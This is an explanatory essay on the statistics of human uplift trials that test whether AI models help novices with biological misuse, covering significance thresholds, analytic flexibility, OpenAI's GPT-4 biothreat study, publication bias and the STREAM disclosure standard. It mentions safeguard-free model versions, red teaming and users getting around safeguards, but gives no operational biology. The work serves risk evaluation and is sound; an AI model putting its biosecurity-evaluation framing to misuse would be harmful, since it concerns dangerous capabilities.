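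For that reason, neither the developer nor the research team should set the bound alone. A developer benefits from a high bound, which makes a model easier to clear, while a research team benefits from a bound it can afford to test. A government body could set the bound publicly before the trial, with researchers advising on how much the trial would cost under each option. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related role for national AI safety institutes, which would arrange an independent review of uplift studies' methods before data collection.

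Sometimes the smallest unacceptable increase in the success rate will be too small for a trial to rule out in practice. If even a 20% relative increase were unacceptable, ruling it out from a baseline of 6.6% would take more than 5,000 people per arm. No laboratory could realistically run that study, so a decision about release would have to rest on other evidence or on a precautionary rule.

Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as a ratio, which is infinite for tasks that nobody can do without AI. They treat an infinite ratio as a sign that a model has given people an entirely new capability, which calls for the highest level of scrutiny. This makes sense for the true success rates, but it is risky to apply to the results of a small trial. Suppose 1% of people succeed whether or not they have AI. A trial with 76 people per arm would then have about a one-in-four chance of producing an infinite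 ratio, with no successes in the comparison arm and at least one in the AI arm, even though the model had no effect.

### How strict should the significance threshold be?

Two sets of recommendations from 2026 prioritize avoiding different errors. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the threshold at 0.05 but want at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern. They argue that overlooking a model that pushes an attacker past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm. They also want lenient corrections when a study tests many hypotheses, because strict ones can hide real risks.

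The stricter threshold of 0.005 comes from a 2018 proposal by 72 researchers. *Big little lies* explains that this threshold cuts the maximum rate of false positives tenfold if nobody engages in questionable research practices. But it also lowers power. With 75 people per arm and the success rates that Hong and colleagues had planned for, a two-sided test has about 85% power at 0.05 and about 57% at 0.005.

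*The quest for an optimal alpha* gives a simple way to compare the two kinds of error. In 1,000 hypothetical trials of that size, half test models that truly raise success from 18.8% to 40.4%, and half test models that have no effect.

| Outcome | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Real effects detected | 425 | 285 |
| Real effects missed | 75 | 215 |
| False positives | 25 | 2 or 3 |
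| Share of null results that hide a real effect | 14% | 30% |

The stricter threshold avoids about 22 false positives but adds 140 misses. With the same sample size, it is worthwhile only if a false positive is at least six times as bad as a miss. If only one model in ten had an effect, the stricter threshold would avoid about 40 false positives and add 28 misses, so it would be the better choice unless a miss were more than 1.4 times as bad as a false positive.

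Real effects are probably common in uplift research, and for biological or cyber misuse, missing one could easily do more harm than a false alarm. The argument for a 0.005 threshold is therefore weak for decisions about safeguards. It is stronger for surprising claims that no urgent decision depends on, such as a new theory of how chatbots change people's reasoning. Even there, the stricter threshold makes exaggeration slightly worse, raising the ratio in the example above from about 1.1 to 1.2.

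Recruiting more people would avoid the loss of power. According to *Should We Strive to Make Science Bias-Free?*, both supporters and critics of the 0.005 proposal calculate that keeping 80% power requires 70% more participants. Supporters expect to offset the increase by avoiding later research based on false findings, while critics expect fewer replications and more use of whichever participants are easiest to recruit. For one-sided tests like the one Hong and colleagues used, the increase is 88%, according to *Statistical significance*, a critique from medical imaging research.

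Leung, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of lowering the study design significance threshold to 0.005*, applied the stricter threshold to the designs of 125 mid-stage cancer trials. The median increase would have been 111% in sample size and 2.65 years in recruitment time. That delay would be far more damaging in uplift research, where the models being tested may be obsolete within a year.

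At the 0.05 threshold, raising power from 80% to 95% takes about 66% more people, almost as large an increase as tightening the threshold to 0.005 at 80% power. To detect a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would need roughly 540 people per arm with the stricter threshold and 80% power, or roughly 530 with the ordinary threshold and 95% power. Meeting both demands would take about 800 per arm. A funder can therefore use a similar number of people to protect against either false alarms or misses, and for severe misuse, protecting against misses is the better choice.

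How well a power requirement protects against missing a real danger depends on the effect size chosen. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect of concern. With a baseline of 6.6%, a trial would need about 55 people per arm for 95% power to detect that increase, so the trial by Hong and colleagues was large enough. But a trial that meets this standard could still have a good chance of missing a doubling or even a tripling. If missing a real effect is as harmful as Vaccaro and colleagues argue, a fivefold increase is much too high a threshold.

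The lenient correction that Vaccaro and colleagues argue for also raises the risk of false alarms. If a model has no effect and researchers test five independent outcomes at 0.05 without correction, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will be significant. A company that ran such a trial for every release would get regular false alarms, and its managers might learn to ignore them. Vaccaro and colleagues partly address this by asking researchers to report both corrected and uncorrected p-values, along with full effect sizes and intervals.

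The two proposals overlap despite their different headline numbers. *Principles and Guidelines* also calls for effect sizes and intervals, and recommends graded labels such as "suggestive" and "strong" over a verdict of significant or not. The framework is, by its own account, a starting point that has not yet been tested in practice.

The interval matters more than either threshold when deciding whether to release a model. If the whole interval lies below the smallest effect of concern, the trial supports a claim that the model adds little danger on that task. If the whole interval lies above that effect, the model needs stronger safeguards. If the interval includes it, as the one from Hong and colleagues does when the smallest effect of concern is a doubling, the trial is inconclusive. The safer default is then to keep safeguards in place while a larger trial runs, and requiring p < 0.005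 is too strict for such a temporary precaution.

### Other tasks and newer models

Even a precise null result applies only to the tasks, people and models in the trial. Zhang and colleagues found a fourfold gain in accuracy on computer-based problems (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That interval starts just above where the one from Hong and colleagues ends. The results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues scored answers to problems, while Hong and colleagues scored physical work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both studies, concludes that AI is weakening the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones.

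Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. They tested mid-2025 models on volunteers, most of whom had little practice getting good answers from them, and 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The trial also didn't test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. A determined attacker could have skilled help or more time than the trial's eight weeks.

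People who accept that the effect was small still disagree about why. Some think users lacked tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that comes from experience, while others think the models were not good enough yet. The explanation matters because better models would give better advice, but users might still lack the tacit knowledge to act on it. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience.

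Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers from RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* One planning step required no laboratory skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI arm as getting it right, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had started the hands-on stage with a workable plan. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41%. Counting all 56 as having a workable plan gives a rate of 21%.

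The 41% may overstate how easily novices could do the hands-on work, since people who planned correctly may also have been more capable in the laboratory. But bad advice from the models explains some of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, and they expect that future trials could find greater uplift.

Since large trials cannot keep up with new models, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using data from past trials to predict uplift from a model's benchmark scores, and saving new human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is worrying. This could work once there are enough comparable trials to fit the predictions, but so far there are few. The trial by Hong and colleagues also gives reason for caution about the method, because it tested models chosen for their strong scores on biology benchmarks.

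## How much can choices made during analysis change the result?

Two competent teams can analyse the same trial and get different results. One might count everyone who enrolled while the other leaves out people who stopped attending, or one might compare average scores while the other compares how many people passed. Researchers who make these choices after seeing the data have analytic flexibility. It raises the false-positive rate because each extra analysis is another chance for luck to produce a significant result. If AI access makes no difference, a researcher who can report the best of ten independent tests has a 40% chance of a false positive, compared with 5% for a single test.

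The same freedom can hide a real effect. If a trial has 80% power on each of two independent outcomes, there is a 36% chance that at least one gives a null result, and a team that would prefer to find nothing could present that outcome as the main finding. Psychologists rarely had that preference, but a developer testing its own model might.

### How the false positives add up

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used computer simulations to measure the problem. For each scenario, they generated 15,000 sets of random scores for imaginary participants, with no real difference between the groups and 20 participants per group to start. They analysed each set in several defensible ways and counted how often at least one analysis gave a p-value below 0.05.

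"False-Positive Psychology" first examined the choice between outcomes. A researcher measures two things, such as how much people like a product and how much they would pay for it, and can report either one or their average. When the two outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, this choice raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 9.5%. The rate would be higher for less closely related outcomes, because each would give a more independent chance of a false positive.

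Researchers also choose when to stop recruiting. **Optional stopping** means checking the results along the way and ending the study once they are significant. The false-positive rate was 7.7% when the simulated researcher tested after 20 people per arm and added ten more per arm only if the first result was not significant. It reached 22% when the researcher started with ten people per arm and tested again after each additional person per arm, up to 50. When there is no effect, the p-value drifts up and down as data arrive, and this researcher stops as soon as it happens to be low enough. In a survey that Simmons and colleagues cite, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted using interim results to decide when to stop.

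Researchers also decide which data to exclude. Simmons and colleagues looked through about 30 psychology articles to see how researchers removed implausibly fast responses in reaction-time tasks. Some removed the fastest 2.5%, while others removed anything below a fixed limit, which ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds. None of these rules is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify whichever one gives the better result. Researchers running an uplift trial similarly have to decide how to treat people who miss sessions. Hong and colleagues' cell culture result was significant only among participants who met the attendance requirement.

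Finally, researchers can look for an effect in a subgroup, drop a study arm, or adjust for a **covariate** (a background characteristic such as age or prior experience). The table gives the simulated false-positive rates for each choice and for combinations.

| What the researcher is free to do | False-positive rate at the 0.05 threshold |
|---|---|
| Report either of two outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
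| Add ten people per arm if the first test is not significant | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three arms and report any two of them, or all three | 12.6% |
| Choose outcomes and add people | 14.4% |
| Choose outcomes, add people and use gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

A stricter significance threshold helps less than one might expect, because 21.5% of the simulated studies still had a p-value below 0.01 when all four choices were available.

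Simmons and colleagues also showed how this works with real people. They reported that, among 20 students, those who listened to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" were almost a year and a half younger than those who listened to an instrumental track (p = 0.040). The data were genuine, but the team had recruited 34 students, dropped a third group that heard a children's song, and checked for significance after roughly every ten participants. It had also recorded about a dozen other measures, including the age of each student's father. Adjusting for the father's age lowered the p-value from 0.33 to 0.040, which made the result significant.

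The 60.7% figure comes from a simulation that assumes no effect exists and that the researcher uses all four kinds of flexibility. It does not measure how many researchers do that, or how many of the effects they study are real. *False False Positive Psychology* (2021) describes how the article by Simmons and colleagues led people to suspect that most published results in psychology could be false positives, but the simulation alone cannot show this. But Simmons and colleagues left out many common choices, including exclusions, so researchers may have more than four kinds of flexibility.

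### One analysis can be enough

The simulated researchers try several analyses and keep the best. Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher who runs only one analysis can have the same problem if different data would have led them to a different analysis. The entry *Garden of forking paths* in FORRT's glossary of open research terms describes the garden as a "typically-invisible decision tree".

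In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, Gelman (2018) describes a researcher who notices a striking pattern among men but not women and tests only the men. When a critic points out the other possible comparisons, the researcher truthfully replies that they made only one. Suppose that AI access has no effect in a trial with equal numbers of men and women, and that the researcher would have tested whichever sex showed the larger gap between people with and without access. At the usual 5% significance threshold, the false-positive rate is then almost 10%, even though the researcher calculates only one p-value. Gelman adds that rules for cleaning data or combining scores can also depend on what the researcher has seen.

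Researchers can bias a result through their analysis choices without being dishonest. Simmons and colleagues blame ambiguity about the right analysis combined with a wish for a significant result, which makes the convenient choice look correct. People often call this practice "p-hacking". Gelman (2018), in *People are missing the point on Wansink*, thinks the label can lead critics to accuse honest researchers of cheating, and can lead researchers who know they are not cheating to conclude that their methods are fine. Good intentions therefore do little to protect an AI company or government institute from this bias. Running only one test also does little, unless the team chose the test before seeing the data.

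### How far analysts disagree in practice

In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, part of the SCORE programme, Aczel and colleagues (2026) used real data rather than simulations to measure how analysts' choices affect results. They took one claim from each of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. For each claim, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the original data using the method they judged best. Other researchers then assessed whether those methods were statistically appropriate.

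The Center for Open Science reports that 74% of the reanalyses reached the same conclusion as the original study, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. The reanalyses agreed with the original much less often on the size of the effect. Only 34% gave an estimate within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% came within 0.2.

The disagreement about size may be the more serious problem for a decision about safeguards. If the smallest effect of concern is 0.3 standard deviations, two analysts' estimates of 0.2 and 0.4 would support different decisions, even though both analysts agree that AI access helps.

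Analysis choices may change the results of uplift trials somewhat less than these figures suggest. With random assignment, analysts don't have to decide which existing differences between people to adjust for, as they do with survey or census data. Some of the disagreement may also come from the original studies, if their researchers chose an analysis because it gave a significant result.

### Choices particular to AI trials

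In trials of AI, researchers must also define the treatment by choosing a model version, its settings, its safeguards and the tools it can use. The provider may update the model during the trial, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the version.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much the choice of model, prompt, question and other settings can change the results of experiments where AI models are the subjects. It tested for anchoring, the human tendency to pull an estimate towards a number seen beforehand. Across 2,430 combinations of these settings, the results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have selected combinations that showed human-like anchoring in three different models and presented this as a robust finding.

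Nobody could run 2,430 versions of a human trial, because each would need new participants. But a team can try several models or sets of instructions in pilot sessions and keep the one that performs as expected. Once the trial is over, reanalysing the data takes very little time or money.

Teams also have to decide what counts as using AI. Suppose a chatbot raises the success rate by ten percentage points among people who use it, but a fifth of the AI arm never does. Comparing the arms as assigned gives a difference of eight points, which is the effect of having access. Leaving out the non-users could raise the estimate to ten, or higher if the people who use the chatbot are also the most capable.

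If participants in the comparison arm cheat by using AI, keeping them in the analysis shrinks the measured difference between the arms, while removing them can make the arms no longer comparable. A rule against using AI is also hard to write now that search engines put AI-generated answers above their links.

Researchers then have to score each participant's written plan. Graders can count correct steps, weight the important ones more heavily, or give no credit after the first serious mistake. If a language model does the grading, its version and prompt can also change the scores. If the team sets a cut-off for success, moving it by one point can change how many people pass.

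### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

OpenAI faced most of these choices in an early uplift study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The study tested 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students with at least one university biology course. In each group, 25 people could use only the internet and 25 could also use GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 access had a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the standard model.

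Participants had up to five hours for five written tasks, one for each stage of planning a biological threat. Specialists who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation on ten-point scales. OpenAI also recorded the time taken and how difficult participants found each task.

With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher among experts and 0.41 points higher among students. OpenAI said that none of the differences was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. In a footnote, it added that the accuracy difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, because it would not have adjusted for multiple comparisons.

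OpenAI's **multiple comparisons** covered five outcomes for each of five tasks in two groups of people, making 50 tests. If GPT-4 had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 92%. OpenAI used the **Bonferroni correction**, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests to keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%.

The result depends heavily on which tests count. The table shows four ways to count them and what each would require of a one-sided test with 25 people per arm.

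| Tests counted | Threshold for each test | Smallest significant difference, in standard deviations | Power if the true effect is 0.5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: total accuracy in one group | 0.05 | 0.47 | 54% |
| 2: total accuracy in experts and in students | 0.025 | 0.57 | 41% |
| 10: accuracy on each task, in both groups | 0.005 | 0.76 | 19% |
| 50: every outcome on every task, in both groups | 0.001 | 0.92 | 8% |

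Splitting accuracy into five tasks lowers power further, because one task is a noisier measure of ability than the total of five. If scores on different tasks correlated at 0.3, an effect of 0.5 standard deviations on the total would be only about 0.33 on each task. Each of the 50 tests would then have about a 2% chance of detecting it, compared with 54% for a single test of the total.

OpenAI's footnote implies a p-value below 0.05 for total accuracy, but doesn't give the exact figure or identify the group. The result is significant if this was the only test, but might not be if there were two. OpenAI used a strict correction for multiple tests, but its tests were one-sided, which is more lenient than the two-sided tests researchers more often use. A one-sided p-value of 0.04 becomes 0.08 in a two-sided test, and is then no longer significant.

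If the footnote refers to the experts, their gain of 0.88 points was at least 0.47 standard deviations. A gain that large is hard to call mild, although an estimate from 50 people could easily be exaggerated.

The choice of correction can also change which results are significant. Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when outcomes are correlated, as accuracy and completeness probably are. A common alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. If ten of the 50 tests had p-values of 0.01, all ten would be significant under Benjamini–Hochberg and none under Bonferroni.

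Simmons and colleagues rejected corrections of this kind as a remedy for analytic flexibility because it is often unclear how many choices to correct for. They warned that without an explicit rule, the correction itself gives researchers another choice to make.

### The argument over the correction

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the best-known criticism. He argued that the Bonferroni correction is meant for fishing expeditions, in which researchers try many comparisons with no clear hypothesis. OpenAI started with an obvious question, whether access to a language model makes people more accurate. Marcus thought this called for a single uncorrected test and that OpenAI had under-reported the risk, probably by accident.

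In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) described the correction as the core objection to the study. The corrected result had already shaped how people understood the study. A summary on the forum LessWrong was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, and its author later added a note about Marcus's criticism.

OpenAI's choice to correct for multiple comparisons is defensible. The report does not identify total accuracy as the main outcome, and readers cannot tell whether OpenAI would have picked it before seeing the data. Simmons and colleagues warned against choosing the one significant result out of many and reporting it without correction. OpenAI also disclosed the uncorrected result and cautioned that significance tests guard against false positives, when false negatives may be much more harmful in this field. It interpreted its results to mean that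 the unrestricted model may increase experts' ability to find information about biological threats.

*Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (2024) calls for basing corrections on the inference that researchers want to make. By that standard, a correction for 50 tests is appropriate for the claim that GPT-4 improved at least one of 50 results, but not for the claim that it makes experts more accurate overall, which needs only one test. Marcus is therefore right about overall accuracy, the question that matters most for safety. His case would be stronger if OpenAI had preregistered that test, and he called for a larger follow-up study with a single preregistered test.

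Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. He noted that GPT-4 helped experts on all five tasks in one analysis, and compared this to flipping five coins and getting five tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. The step results in the trial by Hong and colleagues have the same problem.

He also pointed out that on one task, four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, compared with one of 25 without it. If five experts would have reached that score regardless, random assignment would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 arm about 17% of the time. This was also one of ten such comparisons, five for each group, so selecting it afterwards is itself a use of analytic flexibility.

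### Scores and cut-offs

In a separate analysis, OpenAI counted how many people wrote answers accurate enough to cause concern, which it defined as a score of at least 8 out of 10. In principle, only a 10 meant that the answer would work. More experts reached 8 with GPT-4 than without it, but the difference was not significant. A cut-off of 7 gave a similar result. At 9 or 10, so few people qualified on four of the five tasks that the comparison was uninformative.

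An average score can rise only because very bad plans become merely bad, which may not change the danger. Counting how many plans reach a cut-off avoids this problem but discards information, because an improvement from 3 to 7 is ignored while one from 7 to 8 counts as a pass. If 20% of the comparison arm passes and AI access raises scores by half a standard deviation, about 37% of the AI arm would pass. With 25 people per arm, a one-sided test of the pass rates would have less than 40% power, compared with 54% for a test of the average scores. Marcus objected that the cut-off was arbitrary, and that nobody knows how a score in a short solo exercise relates to what a determined group could do.

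The scoring rule mattered too. Someone who missed an early step got no credit for later steps that depended on it. Walsh noted that a person who made one early mistake could therefore score about the same as someone who got nothing right. For example, if a task had ten steps and each depended on the one before, a participant who missed only the second step would score 1, and one who missed only the ninth would score 8. Counting correct steps would give them both 9.

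OpenAI's reason for the rule was that a plan with a failed early step would not work, which is sensible if the aim is to measure complete plans. But the rule makes scores depend heavily on the early steps and could hide help that GPT-4 gave with later ones. A commenter on the LessWrong summary noticed that experts with only the internet did not do notably better than students, and suggested checking whether the scores could reflect expertise at all.

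Some people in the GPT-4 arms never used the model. OpenAI chose to keep them in the analysis because a real attacker might also ignore a useful tool, but it acknowledged that this could understate what the model can do. In the internet-only arms, OpenAI could disqualify participants for any use of generative AI, including the AI features of search engines.

Even the count of GPT-4's refusals depended on the method. A text search found refusals in 30 of the students' conversations and 3 of the experts'. When OpenAI used GPT-4 to flag both refusals and errors, it found 28 affected responses among students and 17 among experts. Safeguards could explain much of the gap between the two groups' gains under the first count, but that explanation looks weaker under the second.

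## Which results never reach the reader?

Readers who want to know how much AI access helps novices can see only the studies that researchers have made public. Publication bias, in which a study's result affects whether it is published, can make this record misleading even when every published study is honest and well run. The bias is hard to measure because nobody outside the research teams knows how many studies are missing. The most direct way to measure it is to get a complete list of the studies that researchers ran and find out what happened to each one.

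### A complete set of experiments

In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) found such a list in the archive of Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a programme that the US National Science Foundation funds. Researchers propose survey experiments, and TESS pays to run the best ones on representative samples of American adults. Reviewers had approved every study in the archive, and TESS requires adequate statistical power, so small samples do not easily explain the null results.

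The archive held 249 studies from 2002 to 2012. Franco and colleagues searched for papers based on them and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies that they could not trace. They excluded seven studies published as book chapters and 21 whose fate or results they could not establish, which left 221. They classed a result as strong if the tests supported most or all of the hypotheses, null if most or all of the hypotheses lacked support, or mixed. They relied on the researchers' own descriptions of their results, because a researcher's view of a result influences whether they write it up. They each coded the papers independently and report about 90% agreement.

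| Result | Studies | Never written up | Written up but not published | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 4% | 34% | 62% |
| Mixed | 82 | 12% | 39% | 49% |
| Null | 48 | 65% | 15% | 21% |

Among the studies that Franco and colleagues examined, null results made up 22% of those run but only 9% of those published. Most of the loss happened before any journal was involved, because researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results. Of the studies they did write up, 59% of those with null results and 64% of those with strong results were published, and the link between result and publication at that stage was not significant. But researchers wrote up only 17 null results, so the 95% interval for the difference in publication rates runs from about −20 to +31 percentage points, and editors may still have preferred strong results.

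Franco and colleagues received detailed explanations from 26 researchers who had not written up a null result. Fifteen had given up because they thought nobody would publish it, even if they found it interesting themselves. Nine had moved on to other projects. The other two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit. In those two cases, the better study went unpublished, and readers saw a weaker one that was more likely to overstate the effect.

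TESS studies are not typical of social science. Franco and colleagues think publication bias is probably worse elsewhere, because TESS researchers have worked hard to get expensive data and so have more reason to publish whatever they find. By the same argument, the largest uplift trials should be the least likely to go unpublished because of a null result. Hong and colleagues, for example, published their null result. A quick internal test with ten people per arm is easier to leave unpublished.

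### Why the direction is harder to predict in AI risk

Psychologists can usually assume that unpublished studies found smaller effects than published ones, but that assumption is less safe for studies of AI risk. Researchers and journals may still favour positive findings. However, a study showing that a model greatly helps people with a dangerous task can also reveal which steps it helps with, so a government or company may keep it secret for security reasons that rarely apply to a null result.

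Commercial interests can discourage developers from publishing both positive and null results. A developer might prefer not to publish evidence that its model helps attackers, or that its coding assistant fails to speed up programmers. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite precedents from other industries for hiding alarming results. They say the drug company Merck deliberately obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. They also cite the tobacco industry's selective funding of sympathetic scientists.

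Suppose AI access improves scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and many teams test it with about 12 people per arm. Each study has a standard error of about 0.4, so a positive estimate must exceed about 0.78 to be statistically significant. About 7% of the studies will reach that level. If only those studies are published, their average is about 0.96, nearly five times the true effect. Withholding only those studies would instead leave an average of about 0.14, slightly below the true effect.

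Hiding alarming results therefore seems to do little harm in this example, but it does more harm when the true effect is larger. The table shows the same calculation for two larger effects.

| True effect, in standard deviations | Share of studies with a significant positive result | Average if only those studies appear | Average if only those studies stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7% | 0.96 | 0.14 |
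| 0.5 | 24% | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 52% | 1.11 | 0.47 |

When only significant positive results are published, the average published effect barely rises as the true effect quadruples, so readers cannot tell a weak effect from a strong one. If those results are withheld instead, the published average falls further below the true effect as the true effect grows. At a true effect of 0.8, half the studies would be missing, and a reader who looked only at significance would see only null results. Withholding alarming findings therefore misleads readers most when a model helps attackers most.

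In practice, selection is less complete than this, and both kinds may happen at once. Readers can reasonably adjust a published effect in psychology down a little, but they don't know which way to adjust one from the uplift literature.

Secret results can still inform decisions if they reach the decision-makers. A company that finds a large uplift can strengthen its safeguards without publishing anything. But the published estimates, which omit that result, mislead people outside the company, including legislators, other developers whose models may pose the same danger, and researchers who use those estimates to plan their next trial.

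### The sixteen studies in the interviews

Paskov and colleagues provide some evidence of how often uplift studies go unpublished. Of the 16 studies they discussed with researchers in mid-2025, nine were published, four were under review, and three were not expected to be published, for proprietary or security reasons.

The true share of missing studies could be much higher than three out of 16. Paskov and colleagues began their search with published uplift studies, which makes published work easier to find than secret work. Only one of their interviewees came from an AI company, and they think this is probably because of limits on what company staff may disclose. For comparison, 52% of the studies in TESS never reached a journal.

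The count also doesn't show the direction of any bias, because it doesn't link publication to results. Suppose all 16 studies were the same size and the 13 published or under review had an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If the three missing studies were the alarming ones, with an average effect of 1.0, the average for all 16 would rise to 0.35. If they found no effect, it would fall to 0.16.

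### Missing studies and missing methods

A study can also be published with too little detail to interpret. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that it is often very hard to work out from a model card (another name for a system card) what an uplift study involved. Readers may not be able to tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether the task was a multiple-choice exam or an intensive planning exercise. A null result from a week of planning is much more reassuring than one from a short exam.

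Readers don't know to look for a missing study, and without it their overall estimate may be too high or too low. If a study is available but its methods are not, readers can see the result but cannot judge how much weight to give it. Publishing more detail about known trials would solve only the second problem.

Some omissions can make a model look safer than it is. McCaslin and colleagues warn about reports that give results only for a model with its safeguards on, since users may later find ways around those safeguards. A reader who isn't told about them could mistake the model's refusal to help for an inability.

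A company might also mention a trial without giving its results. Some commentary on AI and biology claims that Meta did this with a trial of novices in its model card for Llama 4, but the claim is unconfirmed, so Llama 4 is a poor example of a withheld result. The passages of the card quoted by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas do not mention such a trial. They describe repeated red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful responses from a model, and list chemical and biological weapons among the risks that get extra attention. Red teaming differs from an uplift trial because it normally has no comparison group.

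### Why funnel plots say little

Researchers often look for publication bias with a **funnel plot**, which shows each study's estimated effect against its precision. Large studies should cluster around the true effect, while small ones should scatter widely and evenly on both sides of it, forming a funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, the funnel has a gap on one side.

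A funnel plot can reveal missing studies only if the studies measure roughly the same thing. Franco and colleagues note that such methods assume comparable outcomes and effect sizes, and that the choice of precision measure can change the result. Uplift trials have measured completed laboratory procedures, accuracy on biology questions, success at hacking challenges and experts' grades for written plans. A small trial may find a larger effect because it used an easier task or a newer model. The funnel would then be lopsided even if no studies were missing.

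A dozen trials are also too few to detect publication bias reliably. Suppose six small trials have standard errors of 0.4 and six larger ones have standard errors of 0.15, and that publication bias has raised the average of the small trials by 0.2 standard deviations. A test comparing the two averages would have about a 21% chance of detecting the difference. If the true effects also varied between trials with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is plausible for such different tasks, the chance would fall to about 13%.

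Even a symmetrical funnel plot could be missing studies from both sides if some teams abandon null results while others hold back alarming ones.

### What a registry could reveal

TESS knew about every study before its results existed because it had paid for them all. A public registry could make uplift trials known in the same way if teams had to enter each one before it began. An entry could give the sponsor, general subject and expected completion date without revealing dangerous details. If no report had appeared two years after that date, readers would at least know that one was missing. McCaslin and colleagues point uplift researchers to existing registries, including the American Economic Association's registry for randomised trials.

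A voluntary registry would be least likely to include the studies that someone wanted to hide. If a study's results never appeared, the registry would not show what they were, or whether the team had suppressed them or failed to recruit enough people. Someone would also have to follow up on the entries. Franco and colleagues had a complete list and contacted researchers directly, but could not classify 21 of the 249 studies.

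Franco and colleagues suggest that funders could penalise researchers who don't write up their results. A government institute that commissions an uplift trial could make a public summary a condition of the contract. Outside researchers have less leverage when they depend on a developer for access to its model. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a contract can guarantee the right to publish, but Paskov and colleagues add that the terms a team can get depend on the balance of power between it and the developer.

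Changing what journals accept would have a limited effect. Even a journal that promised to publish studies whatever they found could not publish results that researchers never submitted, and most of the unpublished null results in the TESS data were never submitted. Company trials often appear only in model cards, so journals may not be involved at all. Laws can affect those trials more directly, and Paskov and colleagues cite state laws in New York and California that require public reporting of safety evaluations. How much these laws help will depend on whether companies must report every trial or only the ones they rely on.

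### What STREAM requires

STREAM is a standard for what developers should disclose about chemical and biological evaluations in their model reports. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Version 1 has 28 criteria, including whether the report identifies the model version and its safeguards, gives a measure of uncertainty, and describes what evidence would have led to a higher risk rating. A report can earn one point, half a point or no points on each.

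Two of the criteria partly address selective reporting. For full marks, a developer must say whether the published score is the most worrying one it obtained under any test conditions. It must also describe any other important evidence behind its conclusion, which could include tests too sensitive to publish.

But version 1 covers benchmarks, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions, not human uplift studies. An appendix offers provisional advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. It recommends describing how the team chose the task, recruited participants, trained them to use AI and dealt with cheating. These details would answer many of the questions that model cards leave unanswered.

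The appendix's advice on statistical power is to be clear about what an experiment can and cannot show, especially if limited resources led to a small sample. It sets no minimum power and doesn't recommend stating the smallest effect of concern. A developer could arguably follow this advice by writing that its trial was small. It would be more useful to give numbers. For example, a team with 25 people per arm could report that it had about 40% power to detect an effect of 0.5 standard deviations and about 80% power to detect one of 0.8. Readers could then see that a null result was weak evidence against a moderate effect.

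Developers do not yet report even benchmarks consistently. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed and two co-authors (2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. They concluded that developers could easily fix some gaps by copying each other's good practice, but that other aspects of reporting remained relatively neglected.

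McCaslin and colleagues say that a badly flawed evaluation can meet the STREAM standard if the report gives readers enough information to spot the flaws, so a high score does not mean that the evaluation was good. The standard also cannot reliably expose a missing study, because graders score only the evaluations that a report includes. A developer could silently leave out an alarming trial and still score well.

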